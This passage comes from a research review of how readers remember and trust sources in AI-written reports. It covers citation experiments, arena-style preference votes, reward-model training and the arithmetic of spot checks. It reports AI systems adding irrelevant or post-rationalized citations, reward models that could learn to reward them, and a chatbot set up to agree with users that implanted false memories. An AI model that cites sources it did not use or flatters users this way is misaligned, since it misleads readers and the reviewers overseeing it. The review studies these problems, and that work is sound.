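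The wording of a question could make a similar difference for someone using an AI report. If asked "Did injuries fall by 38%?", the planner may answer from familiarity. Asking "Did that figure come from the council's review, or did the report just state it?" at least raises the possibility that the figure had no source. There is little reason to expect the improvement that Lindsay and Johnson found, though, because memories of a picture and a text differ much more than memories of two sentences in one paragraph.

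Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo used two texts, which brings their experiment closer to a report with several sources. Fifty-six Russian speakers with good English watched a one-minute video of a car robbery. They then read two witness accounts, one in Russian and one in English, with five false details in each. For every detail on the test, they said whether it had been in the video, and then whether the Russian account, the English account or neither had mentioned it. They were more accurate about the English account. Even with the difference in language to help them, when they got the source of a false detail wrong, they tended to credit it to the Russian account rather than say that neither had mentioned it.

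### Headlines, tweets and text written with AI

People can also infer a source from the way a statement sounds. In *Reading the news on Twitter*, Bourne, Boland and colleagues (2020) took CNN headlines and Twitter posts and showed half of the headlines as tweets and half of the tweets as headlines. Forty-two students and 32 older adults (average age 71) studied 80 items for a few seconds each. After a short questionnaire, they saw the items again in plain type, mixed with new ones, and said which format each had appeared in. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

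| What people saw | Students who named the right format | Older adults who named the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Headline shown as CNN news | 75% | 81% |
| Headline shown as a tweet | 60% | 34% |
| Tweet shown as a tweet | 83% | 84% |
| Tweet shown as CNN news | 70% | 32% |

*Percentages are average shares of correct source answers.*

When the format did not fit the content, the older adults chose the wrong format about two thirds of the time, although they recognised the items about as well as the students did. Their high scores on the matching items came largely from the same habit of choosing the format that fitted the content, which was correct for those items. Some people also claimed to recognise new items, and their answers show how they guessed, since they had no format to remember. For these new items, the older adults chose the format that fitted the content 85% of the time,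 and the students 65%.

Readers can therefore name sources with high accuracy even when they remember them poorly. A reader who credits every plausible statement about Mill Road to the council will be right about the cyclist counts but, by the same reasoning, wrong about the injuries.

Style was a strong clue in this experiment. When Bourne and colleagues showed the bare text to 41 other people, those people correctly identified 89% of the tweets and 83% of the headlines. An AI report rewrites its sources in a single style, so readers have little besides subject matter to tell them apart.

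Wording can also mislead people about their own work. Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 adults to think of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used it for ideas, they had to paste in its text, so those ideas came from the chatbot. About six days later, they read the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen, and said whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with AI.

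They were right about 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences. The averages hide large differences between the ways of working, which the researchers estimated with a statistical model:

| Who produced what | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone for both | 92% | 92% |
| AI help with both | 79% | 89% |
| Person's idea, AI help with the sentence | 64% | 80% |
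| AI help with the idea, person's sentence | 38% | 79% |

People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually remembered the idea as their own. At the test they saw only the sentence, and they seem to have used it to judge whose idea it was. In the debrief, 58% mentioned that writing style could help them decide.

They had little sense of how badly they were doing. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100 for those ideas, compared with 85 for work they had done alone. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A reviewer who feels sure that a figure came from a particular source may therefore be no more reliable than one who has doubts.

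A cited paragraph can also combine material of two origins in a single style. But the participants were remembering something they had done, and the effort of thinking up an idea or writing a sentence leaves traces in memory. Readers of a report don't have those traces to help them tell the origins apart.

### When people do remember who said what

Source memory isn't always poor. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) put 60 people into groups of three. Two people talked for five minutes while the third sat nearby playing computer chess, and they rotated until every pair had talked. After watching a 20-minute video about astrophysics, the participants took a surprise test in which they wrote down everything they could remember of each conversation, including who said what.

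People named the right speaker 96.5% of the time when they recalled something they had said themselves, 96.1% when their partner had said it to them, and 90.0% when they had overheard it in a conversation.

These people waited longer than the students in the advertising experiments, so a shorter delay can't explain the difference. The number of possible sources doesn't explain it either, since each conversation had two speakers and most of the advertising experiments had two labels. But the speakers gave people more to remember them by than the labels did. A speaker has a face, a voice and a place in the room, and often says things that only make sense coming from that person, such as which hockey team they support. An advertising label was a word in the corner of a screen, and the same word appeared on dozens of other claims.

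The testing method also helped people attribute ideas correctly. The figures count only what people recalled unaided, which was 30% of what they had said, 23% of what their partner had said to them, and 12% of what they had overheard. Overhearers both recalled an idea and named its speaker correctly for only about a tenth of what they heard. Details recalled without a prompt probably come with more of their context. In the advertising tests, by contrast, students had to name a source for every claim they recognised, including many they could not have recalled on their own.

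This affects how far to trust someone's account of a report. An official who mentions a point and its source unprompted is doing something like the conversation test. That official may be more reliable than one who reads a sentence in a meeting paper, finds it familiar and has to say where it came from, but only if they noticed the right source when they first read the report.

The content of a statement also matters. In 13 experiments with 7,510 participants, Mirny and Spiller (2025) found that people remember the sources of opinions more accurately than the sources of facts. They suggest this is because an opinion reveals more about the person who holds it. If the review had said that the council called the lane a success, the planner might well remember whose opinion it was. But a 38% fall in injuries reveals nothing about who counted them, and research reports consist largely of such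 facts.

### From labels to footnotes

These experiments all tested memory. The researchers removed the material, or at least its source labels, before asking about sources, so the results can help explain source misattributions but not scope errors. Participants also could not open a source and check it, which is the main thing a footnote lets readers do.

The labels in the advertising experiments were also much clearer than footnotes, which leave readers to work out how much of the text they cover. Each label applied to the whole of one claim, so participants could forget it but had no reason to wonder what it covered.

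The unlabelled claims in those experiments are the closest thing to an unsupported sentence in an AI report. People saw them among claims from trustworthy sources and had to remember that the unlabelled ones had no source. But each claim appeared alone on the screen, without another claim's label beside it that people could mistake for its own.

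## Experiments and ratings data on citations and trust

Studies of AI answers are closer to the Marrowby reader's situation than memory experiments are, because people judge each answer with its citations in front of them. Most measure how much people trust an answer or which of two answers they prefer. People usually trust an answer more when it has citations, but findings differ on how much it matters whether those citations support the answer's claims.

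### Valid links and random links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people in March 2024 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. About a third of the participants saw no citations, a third saw one per answer, and a third saw five. The citations were bare numerals that showed a web address when hovered over.

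Of the people who saw citations, 110 got what the researchers called valid links, and the other 87 got random links taken from other participants' questions. The researchers found the valid links by searching Google for the text of ChatGPT's finished answer and attaching the top results. These links were post-rationalizations by design, not the sources of the answer. A valid link therefore led to a page that was probably on the right subject but may not have supported the answer.

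Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, a valid citation added an estimated 0.39 points, and a random one added 0.27 points less.

By this estimate, answers with a random citation scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak because 0.13 is not much larger than the standard errors in the same analysis (about 0.09). When people checked a random citation, the answers averaged 7.55, which was statistically no different from answers with no citations.

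Link checking can explain only about 0.07 of the 0.27-point trust gap between answers with valid links and those with random ones. People had to hover over a citation number to tell whether its link was random, and they did so for only about a tenth of the cited answers. The answers with random links that they checked scored roughly 0.7 points below the average for valid links. The rest of the gap must come from answers whose links nobody had checked, which is harder to explain. Finding a bad link could have made people trust later answers less, but Ding and colleagues found no drop in trust after a check.

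The two groups may simply have contained different people. The analysis treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them and some people rate everything generously. To allow for this, the standard errors should be multiplied by

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same person. If ρ were 0.3, which is a guess, the standard errors would nearly double. The benefit of a valid citation would still just pass the usual test of significance, but the difference between valid and random links would not.

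A much larger experiment found no such difference. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed search results on nine subjects, including gun control and vaccine schedules, to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some people saw AI answers with reference links, and others saw them without links. The links raised trust as much when they were broken or made up as when they were correct. The researchers compared each person's ratings of good and bad links, so a chance difference between groups can't explain the result. The effect was larger among people without a college degree, and was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects.

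These results suggest that a citation can increase trust before anyone looks at it. They don't mean that people are indifferent to bad links, since many participants probably never found out that the links were bad.

### How often people check

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. When answers had five citations, 58% of people checked at least once, compared with 25% when answers had one.

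Even these figures overstate how much people checked, because resting the mouse on a numeral counted as a check. Doing so showed only a web address, which can reveal that a link is off the subject but not whether the page supports a particular sentence. Some checks may also have been accidental, especially with five numerals on the screen.

People who checked the citations tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. People may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or they may have begun to doubt it because of what they saw.

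Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, recorded how often 12 students hovered over and clicked references while using nine AI systems. They asked the students to judge whether the answers were accurate, without mentioning references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references were poor.

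Interviews and observation help explain why people check so little. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. The participants found answers more trustworthy when they had citations, but felt no need to check the citations. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) valued sources but admitted they might not take the time to look at them. Several took the presence of sources as a sign that the system had gathered evidence. That inference is wrong when a citation is post-rationalized, even if the source agrees with the claim.

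Reviewers may well check more sources than the participants in Ding and colleagues' study, who were paid two dollars to ask whatever they liked and had little at stake in the answers. An official about to publish a figure has a better reason to open the source. But a long report can have hundreds of citations, and even a diligent reviewer may open only some of them.

### Votes from the public and from researchers

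Other evidence comes from websites where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models side by side, and vote for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025, *Search Arena*) ran such a site for models that search the web. In seven weeks it collected more than 12,000 votes, and its 11,650 users came from 136 countries.

To find out what the votes depended on, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts votes from the difference. They added features of the answers, so that

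P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + γ*z*))

Here *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the strengths of the two models, and *z* is the standardised difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. If the two models are equally strong, a γ of 0.29 means that an answer one standardised unit ahead on the feature wins about 57% of the time.

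An AI model split the answers from around 800 conversations into claims, read the page cited for each claim, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as well as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The researchers examined the irrelevant citations and found that some models had invented connections, cited loosely related pages, or stated inferences that went slightly beyond the source. The sentence about Marrowby residents giving up driving is such an inference, and a voter would have to read the source closely to object to it.

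These are correlations, and answer length may account for part of both coefficients, because longer answers have room for more citations of every kind and voters preferred longer answers. Length is less likely to explain why the two coefficients are so similar.

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar site for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. Their first 102 voters were researchers, nearly all graduate students. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. An AI model labelled the citations behind 3,000 votes.

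| Feature of the answer | Coefficient in Miroyan and colleagues | Coefficient in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15 (includes contradicting) |
| More contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant |
| Greater length | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The researchers favoured answers whose citations supported them and marked down answers whose citations did not. The number of citations hardly mattered to them.

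Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked again at 12,249 of these votes and separated the number of citations from their variety. They measured variety as

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>i</sub>

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites three papers once each scores 1.58. If it cites each of them twice, it has six citations but still scores 1.58.

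The researchers preferred more variety but fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern, with larger effects, in 169 comparisons from another set of scientific questions. Most of their data are the SciArena votes, so their results don't independently confirm those of Zhao and colleagues.

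With variety held constant, more citations largely means citing the same sources again. This may be why the number of citations had a slightly positive coefficient in the original analysis and a negative effect in the new one. The negative effect is awkward for anyone who wants clear citation spans, because the simplest way to show that a source supports four sentences is to cite it after each one. Wikipedia's editors call that overkill, and the researchers who voted may have felt the same. But nobody experimentally added or removed repeated citations, so something else about those answers may have put them off.

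### Why the votes conflict

Expertise is an obvious explanation. A specialist may know a cited paper well enough to see, without opening it, that it doesn't support the claim, while a member of the public asking about an unfamiliar subject has to read the page or trust the citation.

But experts could also produce this result without looking at the citations. Answers with unsupported claims probably contain more mistakes, and if researchers vote against answers with mistakes, answers with bad citations will lose more often.

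The two groups also asked different kinds of questions. Only about a fifth of the public's questions were requests for a simple fact, and many of the rest were requests for recommendations, advice or creative writing. Someone choosing between two holiday plans may care little whether each link supports the sentence beside it. The researchers asked about published science, where misrepresenting a paper is a serious fault. In the researchers' comparisons, both models also used the same set of retrieved papers and wrote in plain text, so voters had fewer differences in style to react to.

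*Access to sources* may also have helped. According to Hou and colleagues, the researchers could consult the cited works while they voted. These were academic papers, most of which state their main findings in an abstract. The public's answers cited sources ranging from news sites to TikTok videos, and finding one claim in a long web page can take some time. However, the votes don't record whether voters opened any of the sources.

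Differences in analysis may explain some of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, while Miroyan and colleagues kept them separate. If the researchers rating the answers heavily penalized contradicting citations but ignored irrelevant ones, the combined category would still have a negative coefficient. The two studies also used different AI models, with different instructions, to label the citations.

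Separating these explanations would require showing the same pairs of answers to experts and to the public, with the sources available to half of each group. Going by the votes so far, some readers prefer well-supported answers, but it isn't safe to assume that a general audience will.

Even the researchers' preference concerns whole answers, so an answer with nine good citations and one unsupported figure could easily win. Zhao and colleagues also moved every citation to the end of its sentence before showing the answers to voters. In their example, the citation originally came right after the name of a paper's lead author. Once it was moved, voters could no longer tell from its position whether the source supported the whole sentence or only the first few words.

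### True and false news from the BBC

The trust experiments with random links used wrong sources with answers that were usually fine, whereas the Marrowby paragraph has a genuine source and a wrong figure. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the Marrowby case in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, but with news rather than AI text.

In the experiment, 2,580 British WhatsApp users saw a mock-up of a message about climate change or voter identification. The message was either true or false, and it either carried the BBC News logo and a link or named no source. One false message said that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century. The true version gave a drop of 0.1 to 0.2°C. As with Marrowby's injury figures, a reader would have trouble spotting the wrong number without checking.

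Participants rated how likely the message was to be true on a scale from 0 to 4.

| | True news | False news |
|---|---|---|
| BBC named as the source | 2.01 | 1.89 |
| No source | 1.84 | 1.65 |

The BBC's name raised belief in true and false news by similar amounts. As a result, people found false news with the BBC's name about as credible as true news without a source. The name also made them less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information, and more likely to say they would stay silent. It had no significant effect on whether they planned to check the message.

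The effects were small, and naming the BBC explained less than 1% of the variation in credibility. The researchers had expected it to increase the credibility of false news more than that of true news. They found no sign of this, but that doesn't prove the two effects are equal.

This experiment shows how crediting a claim to the wrong source could affect whether a reader believes it. If the planner thinks the 38% figure came from the council, the council's reputation may make the figure more believable, whether or not it is true. But the WhatsApp messages told people that the news came from the BBC, whereas a reader of the Marrowby paragraph would have to infer the source. The experiment didn't measure how often readers infer the wrong one.

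### Using ratings to train models

Developers also use people's preferences to train AI models. In a common method, they collect votes between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, usually through the same kind of formula that the voting sites use:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))

The developers then adjust the AI model to write higher-scoring answers. Any feature that correlates with winning votes can raise the score, including features the voters didn't mean to reward.

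A reward model trained on votes like those that Miroyan and colleagues collected would, if it learned the pattern in their analysis, reward an irrelevant citation about 93% as much as a supporting one (0.27 against 0.29). Finding a page on the right subject is much easier than finding one that supports a specific claim. An AI model trained with this reward model would therefore have little incentive to find real support, and some incentive to add a citation to a sentence that has none.

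The evidence is correlational, but that offers little reassurance. Hou and colleagues point out that a model can learn to rely on a feature even if that feature doesn't cause people's preferences. If irrelevant citations tend to appear in longer answers, and people vote for longer answers, a reward model may still learn to favour irrelevant citations.

Training can change how models cite. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) collected people's judgments about which kinds of text most need a citation, and medical text ranked highest. They then brought models' behaviour closer to those judgments using direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. They studied where people want citations and did not address whether the citations support the text. None of these studies trained a model on votes between cited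 answers and then measured whether its citations got worse, so the idea that such training would worsen citations remains a prediction.

Expert votes would create better incentives, but experts are scarce and expensive, so developers often use AI models as judges instead. Hou and colleagues tested four such judges, none of which could open the sources, on pairs of answers to scientific questions. The researchers changed only the reference list of one answer in each pair. When they gave references false or impossible years, or scrambled the words in the titles, the judges' preference for that answer fell by 6 to 20 percentage points. When they swapped the web addresses so that titles no longer matched their links, it fell by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. Training a model on such judges' preferences would therefore reward tidy references much more than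 links that lead to the right work.

AI judges are also a poor substitute for the researchers' own votes. The best judge Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer, stronger models may do better, particularly if they can open the sources. Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining predicted preferences with objective measures, such as whether citations match their claims. That would reduce the problem if the measures were reliable. But an evaluation that counts a citation only toward the sentence containing it would still miss uncited sentences that readers credit to a nearby source.

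### Which claim readers think a citation supports

Trust scores and votes apply to a whole answer, so they don't show which sentences a reader thinks the source supports. Someone who gives a cited three-sentence answer 8 out of 10 may think the source supports all three sentences or only the last one, or may never have considered the question.

A reader's trust in a claim also doesn't always show whether they made a scope error. A planner who thinks the council massages its statistics could wrongly believe that the review reported the 38% fall and still distrust the figure. Another planner could see that the figure has no source but accept it because it sounds right. A trust score would be low for the first planner, who made the scope error, and high for the second, who read the citation correctly.

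A single search of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, found no experiment that asked readers which claims in an AI answer they thought a citation supported. Such an experiment may exist, since the search did not cover psychology or medical journals.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how accurate a chatbot's claims about data seemed when accompanied by citations, computer code or no explanation. Every task showed one claim with at most one citation. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of an explanation, but it could not test whether readers assume a citation also supports a neighbouring claim.

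## Why mixed support is hard to review

A reviewer could find the problem with Marrowby's injury figure by noticing that the sentence seems wrong, or by looking for the figure in the council's review. People are poor at noticing small errors in fluent text. Checking the source works much better, but it takes time, and a handful of checks will often miss every error in a report that is mostly right.

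### Small alterations

In an early experiment on noticing errors, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024, *Fakes of Varying Shades*) had GPT-3.5 answer general-knowledge questions correctly and then write two false versions of each answer, one with a subtle fabrication and one with conspicuous ones. In one example, GPT-3.5 changed a colour from white to pale violet in the subtle version. In the conspicuous version, it changed the colour to neon green and added that the world's space agencies were keeping it secret.

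Each of 419 people in the United States rated 18 answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 meaning unsure. About half saw a warning next to each answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 560 people and answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Some people saw three Google results with each answer and others ran their own search, instead of getting a warning.

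| Average accuracy rating | Genuine answer | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| 2024, warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| 2025, no search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| 2025, search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| 2025, people searched for themselves | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

In every condition, people found minor errors more believable than major ones. The warning lowered their ratings of both kinds of error but barely changed their ratings of genuine answers, so it didn't just make them suspicious of everything. But it didn't help much. People rated 32% of the minor errors as inaccurate with the warning, compared with 25% without it. These figures leave out people who answered "unsure", some of whom might have gone on to check.

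The search results could have helped more, since about nine in ten contained a correct answer, but minor errors still scored about 3.4. People who enjoy thinking hard were better at spotting major errors but no better at spotting minor ones.

Both experiments used short answers without citations, and a model had produced the errors on request. Errors that AI systems make by accident may be easier or harder to notice. Errors in a long report are probably harder to notice, though, because participants judged only one short answer at a time, on a subject they might know something about, whereas few readers of a report would already know a detail such as how many cyclists were injured on Mill Road.

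### False details from chatbots

Other experiments have tested what people remember after a chatbot mixes false details with true ones. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One question was about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

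Some people answered the questions in a written survey, some through a scripted chatbot, and some through a chatbot running on a language model. The researchers had told this last chatbot to agree with whatever people said. When someone confirmed that there was a camera, it congratulated them and added that the footage might show the robbers' faces.

| Share of the five false details that people later reported as true | Straight away | A week later |
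|---|---|---|
| No questions (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is an average of 1.82 false details out of five per person, though it is easy to misread as the share of people who formed a false memory. The false memories lasted, but the gap between this group and the control group shrank from about 26 points to 16 in a week because the control group's memories got worse.

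An AI report doesn't question its readers or praise their answers. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the Marrowby case. Its 180 participants read an article, and most then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. The summary or chatbot was either honest or mixed false points with true ones. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that participants then had to say whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Anyone who said yes to a false point credited the AI's invention to a genuine source.

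People who had talked to the misleading chatbot made this mistake most often. The results for the misleading summary, which is more like a report, are less clear. According to the researchers' abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

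Nobody seems to have directly replicated either chatbot experiment, but there is a recent replication of the older research they build on. *The misinformation effect (2026)* repeated a classic 1978 eyewitness experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues. The effect was robust, but part of it came from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The same could be true of the robbery experiment, where an "AI police chatbot" had just told people that their wrong answers were correct.

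*Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* summarises research in which warnings also reduced this kind of error, even when they came after the false details. The warning in that study told people to rely on their own memory of the event. Marrowby's planner has never read the council's review, and so has no memory of it to rely on.

### Judging by quality

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) used an open-ended online survey to ask 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how they recognise AI errors. About two thirds of those who used AI systems said they had come across hallucinations. Of these, 58% said the main sign was poor content quality, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. One person wrote that the answers were "inconsistent or simply wrong".

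People can only describe the errors they noticed, so the survey probably overstates how useful poor quality is as a sign of error. Someone who believed a well-written false answer would not have reported it. One participant said they hadn't noticed any hallucinations but couldn't rule out having been affected by them.

A sign of error is useful only if it is more common in bad claims than in good ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

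odds that a claim is bad, after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | bad) / P(sign | good)

The same system wrote all four sentences of the Marrowby paragraph in the same clear style, so readers can't tell from the prose which ones to doubt. The citation doesn't help either, since the link works and leads to a council review of the right cycle lane.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated patient record that mentioned a decision to increase diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The increase was in the record, but the reason was wrong. The patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't been done yet. The stated reason was plausible, and the clinician rating the summary found the error by going back to the full record. Raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in summaries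 written by clinicians, so such errors aren't peculiar to AI.

Human review can work very well when the reviewer knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician correcting notes of their own consultation was there when the patient spoke. Even then, omissions were harder to find than mistakes, because the reviewer had to notice that something was missing. Someone reviewing the Marrowby paragraph has the same trouble with its last sentence, which doesn't mention that nobody asked the cyclists how they used to travel.

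Reviewers who weren't there have to check the claims. In a US survey of 1,503 people by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*), many respondents reported checking AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Such a comparison tests whether a claim is true, but not whether the cited source supports it. There may also be no other website to compare a local injury count with.

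### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose a report makes 60 claims, six of them unsupported. A reviewer picks five claims at random and gives each a *full check*, which means opening the source and comparing it with the claim. Assume for now that a full check is always accurate. Real error rates vary between systems.

The first claim has a 54 in 60 chance of being a good one. If it is, the second has a 53 in 59 chance, and so on, so the probability that the reviewer misses all six bad claims is

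(54/60) × (53/59) × (52/58) × (51/57) × (50/56) ≈ 0.58

More often than not, the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

The chance of missing all six bad claims is higher if some of them have no citation. Suppose three have none, and the reviewer picks only from the 57 claims that have one. The reviewer can then pick only three of the bad claims, and the chance of missing them all rises to 76%. A scope error can help a reviewer catch an uncited claim. A reviewer who thinks the marker in the Marrowby paragraph covers all four sentences may look for the injury figure in the council's review and discover that it isn't there, while one who correctly sees that the sentence has no citation may move on because there is no source to open.

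Clean checks also say little about the rest of the report. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking it equally likely that the report is wholly sound or that it has six bad claims. A sound report always passes five checks, and a bad one passes 58% of the time, so after five clean checks

P(sound) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58) ≈ 0.63

| Full checks | Chance of missing all six bad claims | Chance of missing all, if three are uncited and the reviewer skips uncited claims | Chance that the report is sound after clean random checks |
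|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 76% | 63% |
| 10 | 32% | 55% | 76% |
| 20 | 8% | 27% | 93% |
| 30 | 1% | 10% | 99% |

*The last column assumes that the reviewer samples from all 60 claims.*

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six bad claims, the reviewer would need 23 checks. At 2.4 minutes each, the upper figure for the people who labelled Wikipedia citations, those checks would take 55 minutes, and checking all 60 claims nearly two and a half hours. If the report had only one bad claim, five random checks would miss it 92% of the time.

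A quicker check is to see whether the link opens a page on the right subject. If all six bad claims cite real, relevant pages, or sit beside citations to such pages, this check detects none of them. Sound and unsound reports then pass equally often, so after 60 such checks the chance that the report is sound is still 50%. Many users do even less. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, most people who saw citations never hovered over one.

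Full checks can also miss bad claims. If a reviewer recognises a bad claim only four times out of five, the chance of five checks finding nothing rises from 58% to 65%. Tiredness may make this worse. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, asked 504 people to judge whether news items were real or fake. Participants recognised 71.2% of the fake items in their first ten judgments, but only 60.9% in their 21st to 30th. They were also more accurate when they took more than 34 seconds. However, participants made fewer than five judgments each on average, so the later figure comes from the few who kept going, and they may have differed from the rest. Participants also had no sources to compare the news with.

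### When errors cluster

The calculation treats any six of the 60 claims as equally likely to be the bad ones, but one misread source could produce several bad claims in the same passage. This makes no difference to a reviewer who picks claims at random from the whole report, because the location of the bad claims doesn't affect which ones are picked.

Whether unsupported claims cluster greatly affects what a reviewer finds by checking one passage thoroughly. Suppose a report has 60 claims in twelve paragraphs of five, and six of the claims are unsupported. If those six are in six different paragraphs, a reviewer who checks one whole paragraph will miss them all half the time. If they are in just two paragraphs, the reviewer will miss them all 83% of the time. Checking one claim in each of five paragraphs would miss them all 58% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second. Spreading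 the checks is therefore safer when errors cluster, and once a check fails, the neighbouring claims are the obvious ones to check next.

Errors can also cluster in certain reports. A system might write most of its reports well but occasionally go badly wrong, perhaps because it failed to open its sources. If a reviewer thinks a report is equally likely to be sound or to have 30 bad claims out of 60, five clean random checks raise the chance that it is sound from 50% to 97%, because five checks would miss all 30 bad claims only 3% of the time. Spot checks are much better at catching a report full of errors than at finding a few errors in a good one.

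Errors of one kind may also cluster. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated AI summaries of hospital stays. Of the 17 lowest ratings for correctness, 14 were for cases initially attributed to errors in dates counted from the operation. A reviewer who knows a system's weak point can focus on it. If all six bad claims are among the report's 20 statistics and the reviewer checks five of those statistics, the chance of missing all six falls from 58% to 13%.

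### Choosing what to check

Experts usually check the claims that seem doubtful rather than a random selection. How much this helps depends on how well their doubts match the actual errors.

Suppose an expert marks 12 of the 60 claims as doubtful. The table compares using all five checks on doubtful claims with using three on doubtful claims and two on the other 48.

| Bad claims among the 12 doubtful ones | Chance of missing all six with five doubtful claims checked | Chance of missing all six with three doubtful and two others checked |
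|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 23% |
| 2 | 32% | 46% |
| 1 | 58% | 60% |
| 0 | 100% | 76% |

If the expert's doubts were unrelated to the errors, about one of the 12 doubtful claims would contain an error, and the expert would find errors no more often than someone checking at random. An expert whose doubts picked out four of the six errors would nearly always find at least one. Checks that found no errors would also be stronger evidence that the report is sound, raising the chance from 50% to 93%.

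In the experiments on altered answers, people rated even answers with minor errors lower than genuine ones, which suggests that their doubts are better than chance. Specialists should do better still in their own field. But a transport planner who looks for implausible numbers may pass over a 38% fall in injuries, because new cycle lanes can plausibly have that effect. An expert who checks only doubtful claims will miss every bad claim if they all look plausible, as in the bottom row of the table.

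AI systems can also raise the doubts, and they can read all 60 claims without getting tired. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers (2026)* planted errors of varying subtlety in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Like the people in the experiments on altered answers, AI reviewers generally found more of the blatant errors, although the strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtlest.

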